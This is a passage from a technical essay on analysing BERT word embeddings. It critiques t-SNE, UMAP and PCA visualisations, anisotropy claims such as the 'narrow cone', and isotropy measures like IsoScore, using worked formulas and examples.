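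A word's position in the input may also affect where its vector lies. BERT's input marks each token as part of the first or second passage, a distinction unrelated to meaning. In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) ran pairs of consecutive sentences from books through BERT-large and grouped each word's last-layer vectors by passage. The vectors were systematically closer to their own group's average than to the other group's, with an effect size of 0.527 standard deviations, usually considered medium.

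But a group of vectors is always closest to its own average in this sense. For vectors $v$ with average $\bar v$ and any other point $r$,

$$\text{average of }\|v-r\|^2=\text{average of }\|v-\bar v\|^2+\|\bar v-r\|^2.$$

The last term can't be negative, so the comparison would favour a group's own average even if the passage markers had no effect on BERT's representations. Chance would also produce a larger difference for rare words, whose averages are less stable, and that is the pattern Mickus and colleagues report. The missing control is to split each word's occurrences at random and measure the effect again.

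Their comparison of sentence vectors doesn't have this flaw. They added up the word vectors in each sentence of a pair and checked whether the cosine between the two sums agreed with human ratings of the sentences' similarity. The rank correlation was 0.48 when BERT processed the sentences separately and 0.36 when it processed them together as first and second passage. The passage markers could have caused the drop, but so could attention between the two sentences. Such attention also moved words towards the wrong sense when Coenen and colleagues joined sentences with "and".

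## Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

The map on which the meanings of "die" form separate clusters was made with UMAP, and the maps of "bank" were made with t-SNE. Both algorithms place points on a plane so that close neighbours in the full space stay close together. Well-separated groups in the data usually appear on the map. But we can learn little about the original vectors from some other features of the map, such as the width of a cluster or the gap between two clusters.

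### How t-SNE places points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. The algorithm first converts distances into neighbour probabilities. For a point $x_i$, the probability of another point $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

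If a point has three others at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and $\sigma_i=1$, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and t-SNE adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until

$$-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}=\log_2(\text{perplexity}).$$

If the probability were split equally among $m$ neighbours, the perplexity would be $m$. In the example it is about 1.7, because one neighbour has most of the probability. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended values between 5 and 50. The algorithm then averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by the number of points, $n$, to give each pair one value, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

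On the plane, t-SNE computes similar values from the map positions $y_i$, but with a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

This curve comes from Student's t-distribution and has a heavy tail, so it falls slowly. At a distance of 5 it is $1/26$, while the bell curve with $\sigma=1$ has dropped to about four millionths. The heavy tail is necessary because a plane has much less room than a high-dimensional space. In 768 dimensions, a point can have hundreds of moderately distant neighbours, and they would crowd together on the plane if the map had to reproduce their distances.

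Finally, t-SNE moves the map points by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of values:

$$\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The loss weights each pair by $p_{ij}$, so separating close neighbours increases it a lot, while placing unrelated points side by side increases it only a little. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum, so different runs can produce different maps.

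### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville published in 2018, starts from a graph of nearest neighbours. The user sets their number, n_neighbors, here written $k$. For each point $i$, let $\rho_i$ be the distance to its nearest neighbour. UMAP gives each of the $k$ neighbours a weight

$$w_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

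and chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, and points outside the $k$ nearest get 0. UMAP then merges the two directions into $w_{ij}=w_{j|i}+w_{i|j}-w_{j|i}w_{i|j}$. Weights of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, become 0.9.

On the map, the similarity of two points is $v_{ij}=1/(1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b})$, and UMAP moves the points to reduce the cross-entropy

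$$-\sum_{i<j}\bigl[w_{ij}\log v_{ij}+(1-w_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\bigr].$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, UMAP applies the push only to a random sample of pairs.

The constants $a$ and $b$ follow from the other main setting, min_dist, which is the distance below which two map points count as practically touching. A smaller min_dist packs linked points into tighter clumps, so how compact a cluster looks depends partly on a value the user chose. A larger n_neighbors makes the graph reflect broader structure and less local detail.

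### Cluster size, density and distance

Neither loss depends on the absolute size of a cluster. If we multiply all distances around a point by 10, $\sigma_i$ also grows tenfold, and so does $\rho_i$ in UMAP. The fractions in the exponents stay the same, so the map does not reflect the change. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrates this with two round clouds of points, one ten times as wide as the other, which t-SNE draws at about the same size. Dense clusters expand and sparse ones contract, so the maps also lose differences in density.

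The maps lose the distances between clusters for a similar reason. If two clusters are 6 widths $\sigma$ apart, the bell curve gives pairs across the gap a weight of about $10^{-8}$. At 60 widths the weight is far smaller, but both weights are practically zero, so t-SNE receives almost the same input. UMAP gives these pairs a weight of exactly zero if each point's $k$ nearest neighbours lie in its own cluster.

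Wattenberg and colleagues tried to recover the distances between clusters by changing the perplexity. They made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another pair. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart, but at a perplexity of 50 the map gave a good sense of the true arrangement. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried worked. So the width of the verb's cluster on the map of "die", and its distance from the German article's cluster, can't be read as measurements of BERT's space.

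### Clusters that the data barely contain

A map can also create clusters from noise. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE showed clear clumps because it gave significant weight to only about two neighbours of each point and pulled these chance groups together. The clumps disappeared at a perplexity of 30, so comparing maps at several perplexities would have shown that they were artefacts.

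Changing the perplexity doesn't solve the problem that Bergam and colleagues prove exists. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between different points multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The neighbour probabilities are therefore unchanged, and so are all possible maps, at any perplexity.

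For example, suppose there are two clusters, and the squared distance between points is 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters. Points in different clusters are then three times as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 109. The distances become 10.05 and 10.44, a difference of 4%, but t-SNE still draws the same two separate clusters.

The silhouette score measures this difference. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that are barely separated. In the example it falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset there is another with exactly the same t-SNE maps and a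 silhouette score as close to zero as we like. They built such a dataset to match real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original.

This can matter for word vectors because independent noise has almost the same effect as the constant. If each vector has a random component of about the same length, these components are nearly perpendicular, and all squared distances grow by about the same amount. A slight difference between two senses can then appear on the map as two cleanly separated clusters. Such a map is useful for finding out whether the senses differ at all, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE may filter out noise in this way. But the map is misleading about how separate the senses are and whether there is a gap between them.

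UMAP behaves similarly. Subtracting $\rho_i$ cancels any constant added to the distances, but not a constant added to the squared distances. In a test by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP's map of the impostor had the same clusters as its map of the original data, but in different positions.

Small changes in the input can also change the map completely. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points, all the same distance apart, and altered the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the alteration, t-SNE produced very different maps. The researchers designed the alterations to have this effect, so the result doesn't show that small changes usually do.

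t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues used it to map 400 points that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the map showed both. They then added one point at the centre of the data. In a high-dimensional cloud, the squared distance from a point to the centre is only about half the squared distance to another point, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most others. The t-SNE map lost its two clusters, while the PCA map hardly changed.

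t-SNE can also hide outliers. A point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away its nearest neighbour is, so minimising the loss moves it towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues prove that, with many points, the gap between one point and all the others on a t-SNE map can't be much more than 3.3 times the diameter of the others. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 diameters. They also tested RoBERTa's vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 1,100 outliers left the five topics distinct on the map, but adding 220 badly placed central points halved its silhouette score.

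A cluster on a t-SNE map can be real. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. But a cluster's clean edges on the map are not evidence of a wide gap in the original space.

### Arches from PCA

PCA can also produce a striking shape from random data, even though it doesn't use a neighbour graph. In a 768-dimensional random walk where every step has length 1 and a random direction, the squared distance between two points is about the number of steps between them.

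For a long walk, let $t$ run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With these distances, the coordinate $f(t)$ along any principal component has to satisfy

$$\lambda f''(t)=-f(t),\qquad f'(0)=f'(1)=0,$$

where $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along that component. The solutions are $f_k(t)=\cos(k\pi t)$ with $\lambda_k=1/(k\pi)^2$. The variances add up to $1/6$, so component $k$ explains a share of $6/(\pi k)^2$, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

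The map's horizontal coordinate is therefore proportional to $\cos(\pi t)$ and its vertical coordinate to $\cos(2\pi t)$. Since $\cos(2\pi t)=2\cos^2(\pi t)-1$, the points lie on a parabola. A random walk appears as a smooth arch with a turning point halfway through, although nothing in the walk changes there. The map explains 76% of the variance. An exact Pythagorean embedding of a chain of words has the same squared distances, so a PCA picture of ten such words keeps 78% of the variance.

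Smooth sequences often give nearly the same cosines when the similarity of two points depends mainly on how many steps separate them. A PCA plot of BERT's position vectors, or of one token's vectors from layer to layer, may therefore show an arch with no further meaning. The control is a PCA plot of a random walk with the same number of steps. PCA can also mislead when the points have no order. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) note that a PCA map of equidistant points amounts to a random projection, and show that it can contain apparent groups and outliers.

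### The swirl

In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) reports a spiral band that appears when UMAP maps the differences between word vectors. The word pairs come from the Stuttgart dataset, which lists synonyms and antonyms. For each pair, Luisto subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The BERT vectors are input vectors, which don't yet depend on context, and cover the 4,783 words that are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Luisto repeated the procedure with Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, and with two embedding models from OpenAI.

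The maps also include two control sets. "Shuffled antonyms" are words from the antonym list paired at random, and "shuffled synonyms" are words from the synonym list paired at random. UMAP received all four sets together without labels, and Luisto coloured the points afterwards. Each set formed a thin band, and together the bands made a swirl. The real antonyms and synonyms were mostly separate from their shuffled counterparts.

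Luisto considers whether the swirl is a projection artefact or the result of trying many plots and reporting the odd one. The swirl persists under different UMAP settings and in very different models, which makes an accident unlikely but doesn't rule out a systematic artefact. UMAP equalizes the sizes of clusters at every setting and for every model, for example, and that is not a property of language. All the models also received word pairs from the same lists, so any effect of the lists would recur in each of them.

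The length of the difference vectors could be one such effect. In Luisto's measurements, antonyms and synonyms have similar distributions of cosine similarity, and so do the two shuffled sets. Words in real pairs should be more similar than random words, so their difference vectors should be shorter, at least if all word vectors are about equally long. The cloud would then have a core of real pairs inside a shell of shuffled ones.

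Wattenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to map a similar arrangement, in which a tight group of 75 points sat inside a group 50 times as wide. At a perplexity of 50, the outer points formed a circle in the map, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure.

Length would explain why the swirl disappears in two of Luisto's other tests. It disappears when UMAP uses cosine distance, which ignores length. It also disappears when the two word vectors are joined end to end instead of subtracted, and the length of a joined vector doesn't depend on how similar the words are. But t-SNE, which also uses plain distance, doesn't produce the swirl, so length is at best part of the explanation.

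Shared words are another possible cause. The pairs $(a,b)$ and $(a,c)$ have difference vectors $b-a$ and $c-a$. The distance between these is $\|b-c\|$, because $a$ cancels. If the word vectors are roughly perpendicular and have length 1, the squared distance is about 2, compared with about 4 for two pairs without a common word. Pairs that share a word in the same position are therefore close neighbours. By construction, shuffled antonyms share words with real antonyms, and shuffled synonyms share words with real synonyms.

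This also casts doubt on Luisto's best evidence that the map captures meaning. A small neural network distinguished antonyms from synonyms with an accuracy of 0.70 using BERT's raw difference vectors and 0.93 using the UMAP coordinates, although no word occurred in both training and test pairs. According to the published steps, however, Luisto created the shuffled pairs from the training and test sets together, and assigning a test word to a shuffled set requires knowing whether its pair are antonyms or synonyms. If the code follows those steps, the test labels influenced the map before the classifier used it.

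Removing the shuffled pairs made the swirl more diffuse for Word2Vec and BERT, as this explanation predicts. The swirl stayed crisp for the larger OpenAI model, which also showed distinct shapes with PCA and t-SNE. The evidence for a real structure is therefore much stronger for that model than for BERT.

A few controls would decide most of this:

- Replace each word's vector with a random one but keep the same lists of pairs. If the swirl remains, it comes from shared words.
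- Give each difference vector a random direction but keep its length. If the swirl remains, it comes from the lengths.
- Draw all shuffled pairs from one pool of antonym and synonym words. If the classifier's advantage disappears, it came from the labels.

The swirl is reproducible but so far unexplained, and Luisto offers no hypothesis about its cause. For BERT, the picture shows only the input vectors, not context embeddings.

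### A faithful map of categories that don't cluster

Researchers can check how well a map preserves neighbours. The usual measure, trustworthiness, penalizes false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in the original space. For $n$ points and $k$ neighbours, it is

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_i}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

Here $U_i$ contains the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the map but not in the original space, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ among $i$'s original neighbours. With $k=5$, a point in $U_i$ that originally ranked 12th adds 7 to the sum. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map of many points scores about 0.5 because its neighbours come, on average, from the middle of the original ranking.

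The adjusted Rand index, which Yenicelik and colleagues used to compare clusters with dictionary senses, counts the pairs of points that are together in both groupings and corrects for chance. If $n_{ij}$ points are in cluster $i$ and have label $j$, cluster $i$ has $a_i$ points and label $j$ has $b_j$, then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom n2}.$$

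$E$ is the number of such pairs expected by chance.

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*. They labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others", and took each item's last-layer vector from BERT-base. A UMAP map of the 1,518 items outside "others" had a trustworthiness of 0.948. When k-means divided the same vectors into 12 clusters in all 768 dimensions, the clusters matched the labels with an adjusted Rand index of only 0.081.

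These results are compatible because trustworthiness doesn't use the labels. A map can preserve the original neighbourhoods well even if the categories overlap in the original space. The map is also less exact than a trustworthiness of 0.948 suggests. For 1,518 points and a small $k$, this score means that a map neighbour is on average almost 80 places too far down the original ranking, counting true neighbours as zero.

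Bei and colleagues describe the match between clusters and labels as nearly random, but the low index is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Of the items, 78% were character words, and k-means had to make 12 clusters for four categories. Even if it had found nine equal clusters containing only character words and one pure cluster for each of the other three categories, the index would be only 0.11, because it penalizes every pair of character words in different clusters. The contents of the clusters are more informative. Character words dominated 11 of the 12, and neither space nor causality had a cluster of its own.

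A linear probe could still predict the labels with 94% accuracy, although always answering "others" would have achieved 70%. Much of the probe's accuracy may come from detecting parts of speech, since the labelling rules link pronouns to characters and prepositions to space.

Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, found a similar contrast with 3,600 pairs of concepts. Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier on BERT's vectors identified the type of relation, such as part and whole, with 79% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But pairs with the same type of relation lay close together in the full space only after fine-tuning on the task.

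A separation score computed in the full space is a useful addition to a map. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) provides both for 800 sentences covering four grammatical patterns. Its maps show the clearest clusters at layers 4 and 5. The most compact cluster contains sentences like "He fought his way to the top". But all of these sentences contain the word "way", so even a good separation score wouldn't show that BERT represents the abstract pattern.

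### Drawing the errors on the map

A single quality score doesn't show which parts of a map are wrong. *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that displays errors on the map itself. The program places maps of successive BERT layers side by side and connects each word's positions with a line. Users can make the maps with PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP, a version of UMAP that keeps the layouts of successive layers comparable.

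LayerFlow finds clusters in the full space and draws their outlines on the map. If an outline stretches across several islands, the map has split a cluster. Straight lines connect each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, so a long line marks a neighbour that the map has moved away. Colours show each point's share of false and missing neighbours. Sevastjanova and colleagues list trustworthiness as another name for missing neighbours, which could confuse users because the usual trustworthiness formula penalizes false neighbours.

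In a test of the program, an expert in computational linguistics explored three ambiguous words. For "strike", the neighbour lines showed that PCA had separated many close neighbours, while Aligned UMAP's three clusters mostly agreed with the full space. For "cell", the colours indicated errors in the UMAP map, but the expert traced this to the clustering algorithm, which had merged three senses that the map kept apart. PCA also separated the telephone sense from the others and, in some layers, prison cells from biological cells. The program assigned the senses with GlossBERT, which is itself based on BERT, so the agreement between senses and positions isn't independent evidence.

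In the first four layers, the vectors for "post" were all very similar, and clustering in the full space put nearly all of them in one group. Aligned UMAP still drew distinct clusters, and the neighbour lines showed that many points were in a different cluster from their nearest neighbours. Anyone looking only at the map would have concluded that BERT separates the uses of "post" almost immediately.

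Biologists have similar tools. The software in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* draws small ellipses to show where a map stretches or compresses the data, and flags neighbourhoods that the map has split up.

### Whether to use such maps at all

The fullest argument against t-SNE and UMAP comes from single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. The measurements for each cell form a vector, and biologists use maps of these vectors to identify cell types. Chari and Pachter argue that the maps distort the data so much that exploring data with them does more harm than good.

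They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with those in the full space. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no members in common, was consistently above 0.7. This corresponds to keeping fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours. Groups of cells that were all close together in the full space looked the same on the map as groups that were all far apart. In another test, two methods of merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well, but UMAP showed one result as mixed and the other as unmixed.

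Chari and Pachter also cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss result and say that 10,000 cells would need at least 1,842 dimensions to keep all distances within 20%. This is an overstatement, because the result gives a number of dimensions that is enough for any dataset of that size. A particular dataset may need far fewer, though two are rarely enough.

Chari and Pachter wrote Picasso, a program that forces data into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. They measured how well each map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them. The elephant matched or beat the t-SNE and UMAP maps on these measures, and they concluded that the usual maps are just as arbitrary.

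Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* but rejected the conclusion. Both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues therefore tried to predict each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. The predictions were correct for over 90% of cells with t-SNE and UMAP, and for less than 62% with PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of the original nearest neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5%. A cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map therefore usually share its type, but often aren't its nearest neighbours in the original data.

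The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. This is a convincing answer to the elephant comparison, the only part of Chari and Pachter's paper that they discuss. Their results do not address the lost neighbours or the misleading pictures of mixing.

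Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should compute results from them. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses, which researchers must then check in the full space. The maps remain common. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* calls PCA followed by a neighbour graph and UMAP the de facto standard.

Lause and colleagues found that the cell types had a much higher silhouette score on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full space, which could support either side. They suggest that high-dimensional distances are unreliable and that preserving them may be undesirable. A less favourable reading, based on Bergam and colleagues' theorem, is that the algorithms exaggerate a weak separation. The groups in the simulation were real, so sharper edges helped. A simulation of cells that vary continuously,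 with no separate types, would show how often the same settings produce groups that don't exist.

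## The claim that all word vectors lie in a narrow cone

Measurements in the full space avoid the distortions of a two-dimensional map, but a single number can still mislead. A well-known example is the mean cosine similarity of randomly chosen words, which mainly reflects how far the cloud of vectors lies from the origin and gives little information about the cloud's shape. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that this mean was above zero in every layer of BERT and concluded that the context embeddings of all words lie in a narrow cone.

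### Random words that point the same way

Ethayarajh compared BERT-base with ELMo and GPT-2. He ran the models on sentences from sentence-similarity tests, in which the same words occur in many contexts. For each layer, he averaged the cosine between the vectors of words drawn at random from different sentences. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be close to 0.

Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, had an average cosine near 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until almost any two words in the last layer had a cosine near 1. The average generally rose with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although it was much lower in BERT's last layer than in the layer before. Ethayarajh plots BERT's averages but doesn't give the exact numbers.

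A short calculation shows how narrow such a cone is. For $n$ vectors of length 1, the average over all pairs, counting each vector's pair with itself, is

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}v_i\cdot v_j=\Bigl\|\frac1n\sum_i v_i\Bigr\|^2.$$

The mean cosine is therefore the squared length of the average vector. At a mean cosine of 0.6, that length is 0.77, which is also the average cosine between a vector and the cone's axis, and corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees. In three dimensions, such vectors would form a loose bundle, but in 768 dimensions they can share one direction and still have 40% of their squared length spread evenly over the other 767. Two word vectors can have the same component along the axis and be at right angles in the remaining dimensions. "Narrow cone" is a fair description of GPT-2's last layer, but not of a layer with a mean cosine of 0.6.

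### How much a word's vector depends on its context

Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector changes from sentence to sentence, and used three measures. Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's vectors in $n$ different contexts:

$$\text{SelfSim}=\frac1{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\ne k}\cos(v_j,v_k).$$

It is 1 if context has no effect. Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between each word of a sentence and the sentence's mean vector $\bar s$:

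$$\text{IntraSim}=\frac1n\sum_i\cos(\bar s,v_i).$$

Maximum explainable variance estimates how well one fixed vector could replace all of a word's context embeddings. It stacks those embeddings into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ and computes

$$\text{MEV}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

These values need a baseline. A self-similarity of 0.95 suggests that context hardly matters if the cosine between random words is 0, but if that cosine is 0.99, a word's occurrences are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore adjusted the first two measures by subtracting the mean cosine between random words in the same layer, and the third by subtracting the share of variance that one component explains among random words.

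After this correction, BERT's self-similarity fell with depth. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have few dictionary senses. Ethayarajh infers that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vector more than the number of its senses does, which agrees with the later comparison of paraphrases. Intra-sentence similarity also tended to fall with depth, but stayed above 0.20 in almost every layer. In every BERT layer, a single principal component explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors.

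The random-word baseline is useful, but only subtracting it overcorrects in very anisotropic layers. Suppose all vectors share a part that gives random words a cosine of $c$, and the remaining parts of one word's vectors have an average cosine of $s$. The raw self-similarity is $c+(1-c)s$, so subtracting $c$ leaves $(1-c)s$. With $s=0.5$, the result is 0.40 in a layer where $c=0.2$ and 0.05 where $c=0.9$, although context affects the remaining parts equally in both. Some of the reported fall in self-similarity could therefore come from the rise in anisotropy. Dividing the result by $1-c$ would remove this effect.

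The baseline for intra-sentence similarity doesn't match the measure. It compares random words with each other, while the measure compares each word with an average that includes it. For $n$ vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the cosine with their own mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n+\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)c}.$$

If $c=0.4$, ten unrelated words score 0.68, and subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.28. BERT's values above 0.20 are therefore no evidence that words in the same sentence resemble each other. The right control is the same measure computed on groups of random words, with each group the same size as a sentence.

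The 5% figure can't come from the formula as Ethayarajh defines it. In ELMo's input layer, every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so one fixed vector explains 100%, yet he reports that no layer of any model exceeds 5%. For vectors of equal length, the formula also can't give a value below the raw self-similarity, so the cosines of around 0.5 in the paraphrase study would put the explained share in BERT's last layer at about half or more. Ethayarajh's calculation presumably removed the average vector at some step, which would remove what a fixed vector captures.

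His own benchmarks also suggest that fixed vectors are a better replacement than you would expect from the 5%. He reduced each word's vectors from BERT's first layer to a single vector, their first principal component. These fixed vectors beat GloVe's on seven of nine tests of word similarity, analogy and categorization.

### A shifted cloud and a stretched cloud

The word "anisotropy" covers two different arrangements. A cloud of points can be round but lie away from the origin, so that all its vectors point roughly the same way. Or it can be centred on the origin but stretched, so that most of its variance lies along a few directions. Take two sets of four points:

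- Shifted: $(4,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$
- Stretched: $(10,0)$, $(-10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$

The mean cosine between two points drawn at random, allowing the same point twice, is 0.95 for the shifted set and 0 for the stretched set. By this measure, the shifted set is extremely anisotropic and the stretched set is perfectly isotropic. But the shifted set has the same variance in both directions, while the stretched set has 99% of its variance along one axis.

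Subtracting the mean turns the shifted set into $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose mean cosine is 0. It leaves the stretched set unchanged because that set's mean is already 0. So a high mean cosine that disappears after centring came from a shift, but a mean cosine near 0 doesn't rule out stretching. For example, in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) centred each cluster of GPT-2 embeddings and found that the points still lay around a line, although random pairs had a cosine near 0.

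Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, reject the cone on similar grounds. They argue that the vectors have drifted in common directions and that simply subtracting the mean restores isotropy. Subtracting the mean removes the shift but leaves any stretching.

Adding the same vector to every embedding doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them, so it doesn't affect structural probes or nearest-centroid searches that use Euclidean distance. A linear probe can cancel the shift by adjusting its offset $b$. Of the tools used in the experiments on parse trees and word senses, only cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies.

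### Measuring the shape of the cloud

The variance spectrum, the full list of PCA variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, describes stretching most directly. In a round cloud, all the variances are equal. Explained variance summarizes the list, but it depends on how many components the researcher counts.

Intrinsic dimension is a different property. It is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the cloud, even if the cloud is a curved sheet. The usual estimate relies on how fast a point gains neighbours as we look farther out. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a plane. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

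$$\hat m=\left[\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

Stretching a cloud of points hardly affects its intrinsic dimension. A flat cloud 75 times as variable in one direction as in the other still has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Conversely, a thin curve that winds through all 768 dimensions can have equal variance in each of them but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

Rajaee and Pilehvar used the partition score, which is the smallest value of $F(u)=\sum_i e^{u\cdot v_i}$ divided by the largest, where $u$ ranges over the principal directions of the uncentred data. A value of 1 is supposed to mean perfect isotropy.

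Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argue that none of these measures isotropy properly. They define a cloud as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, and propose a score that they compute as follows:

1. Rotate the cloud with PCA, keeping all $n$ dimensions, and list the variances.
2. Rescale this list so that its length as a vector is $\sqrt n$.
3. Measure its distance from the list $(1,1,\dots,1)$, which a perfectly round cloud would give.
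4. Divide by the largest possible distance, $\sqrt{2(n-\sqrt n)}$, to get a defect $\delta$ between 0 and 1.
5. Convert the defect into an effective number of dimensions, $k=(n-\delta^2(n-\sqrt n))^2/n$.
6. Report $(k-1)/(n-1)$, which is 0 for a line and 1 for a round cloud.

The procedure is simpler than it looks. Because the rescaled list has length $\sqrt n$, most terms cancel and

$$k=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_n^2}.$$

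This is the participation ratio, an established measure of how many dimensions a cloud of points spreads across. The shifted example has variances of 0.5 and 0.5, so $k=2$ and its IsoScore is 1. The stretched example has variances of 50 and 0.5, so $k=1.02$ and its IsoScore is 0.02.

Rudman and colleagues put five measures through six tests on artificial data and report these results:

| Test | Mean cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Variance explained | IsoScore |
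|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the cloud has no effect | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Resizing it has no effect | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Stretching one direction lowers the score | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Rotating it has no effect | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| The score rises in step with the number of dimensions in use | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
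| A small, very different subgroup doesn't dominate | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |

One of the failures listed for the mean cosine looks wrong. Resizing a cloud centred on the origin leaves every angle unchanged, so the mean cosine should pass that test as described. The table is also less neutral than it appears, because the tests follow from a definition of isotropy based only on variance. Ethayarajh asked whether vectors point evenly in all directions, and the vectors in a cloud shifted away from the origin don't, even if the cloud is round. IsoScore is the better measure of shape, but it can't detect that shift.

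On text from Wikipedia, every layer of BERT-base, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), GPT and GPT-2 had an IsoScore below 0.18. Rudman and colleagues conclude that these models use even fewer dimensions than researchers had thought. They found no significant decline in IsoScore from early to late layers, so the rise in mean cosine that Ethayarajh saw probably comes from the whole cloud of vectors shifting further from the origin rather than changing shape.

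A cloud of vectors can have a low IsoScore even when it uses all its dimensions. If one direction of a 768-dimensional cloud has 8% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the IsoScore is only 0.17. If one direction has half the variance and the others still share the rest equally, the IsoScore is 0.004. Rudman and colleagues write that GPT and GPT-2 don't use even one dimension evenly, but by their own formula $k$ is never below 1.

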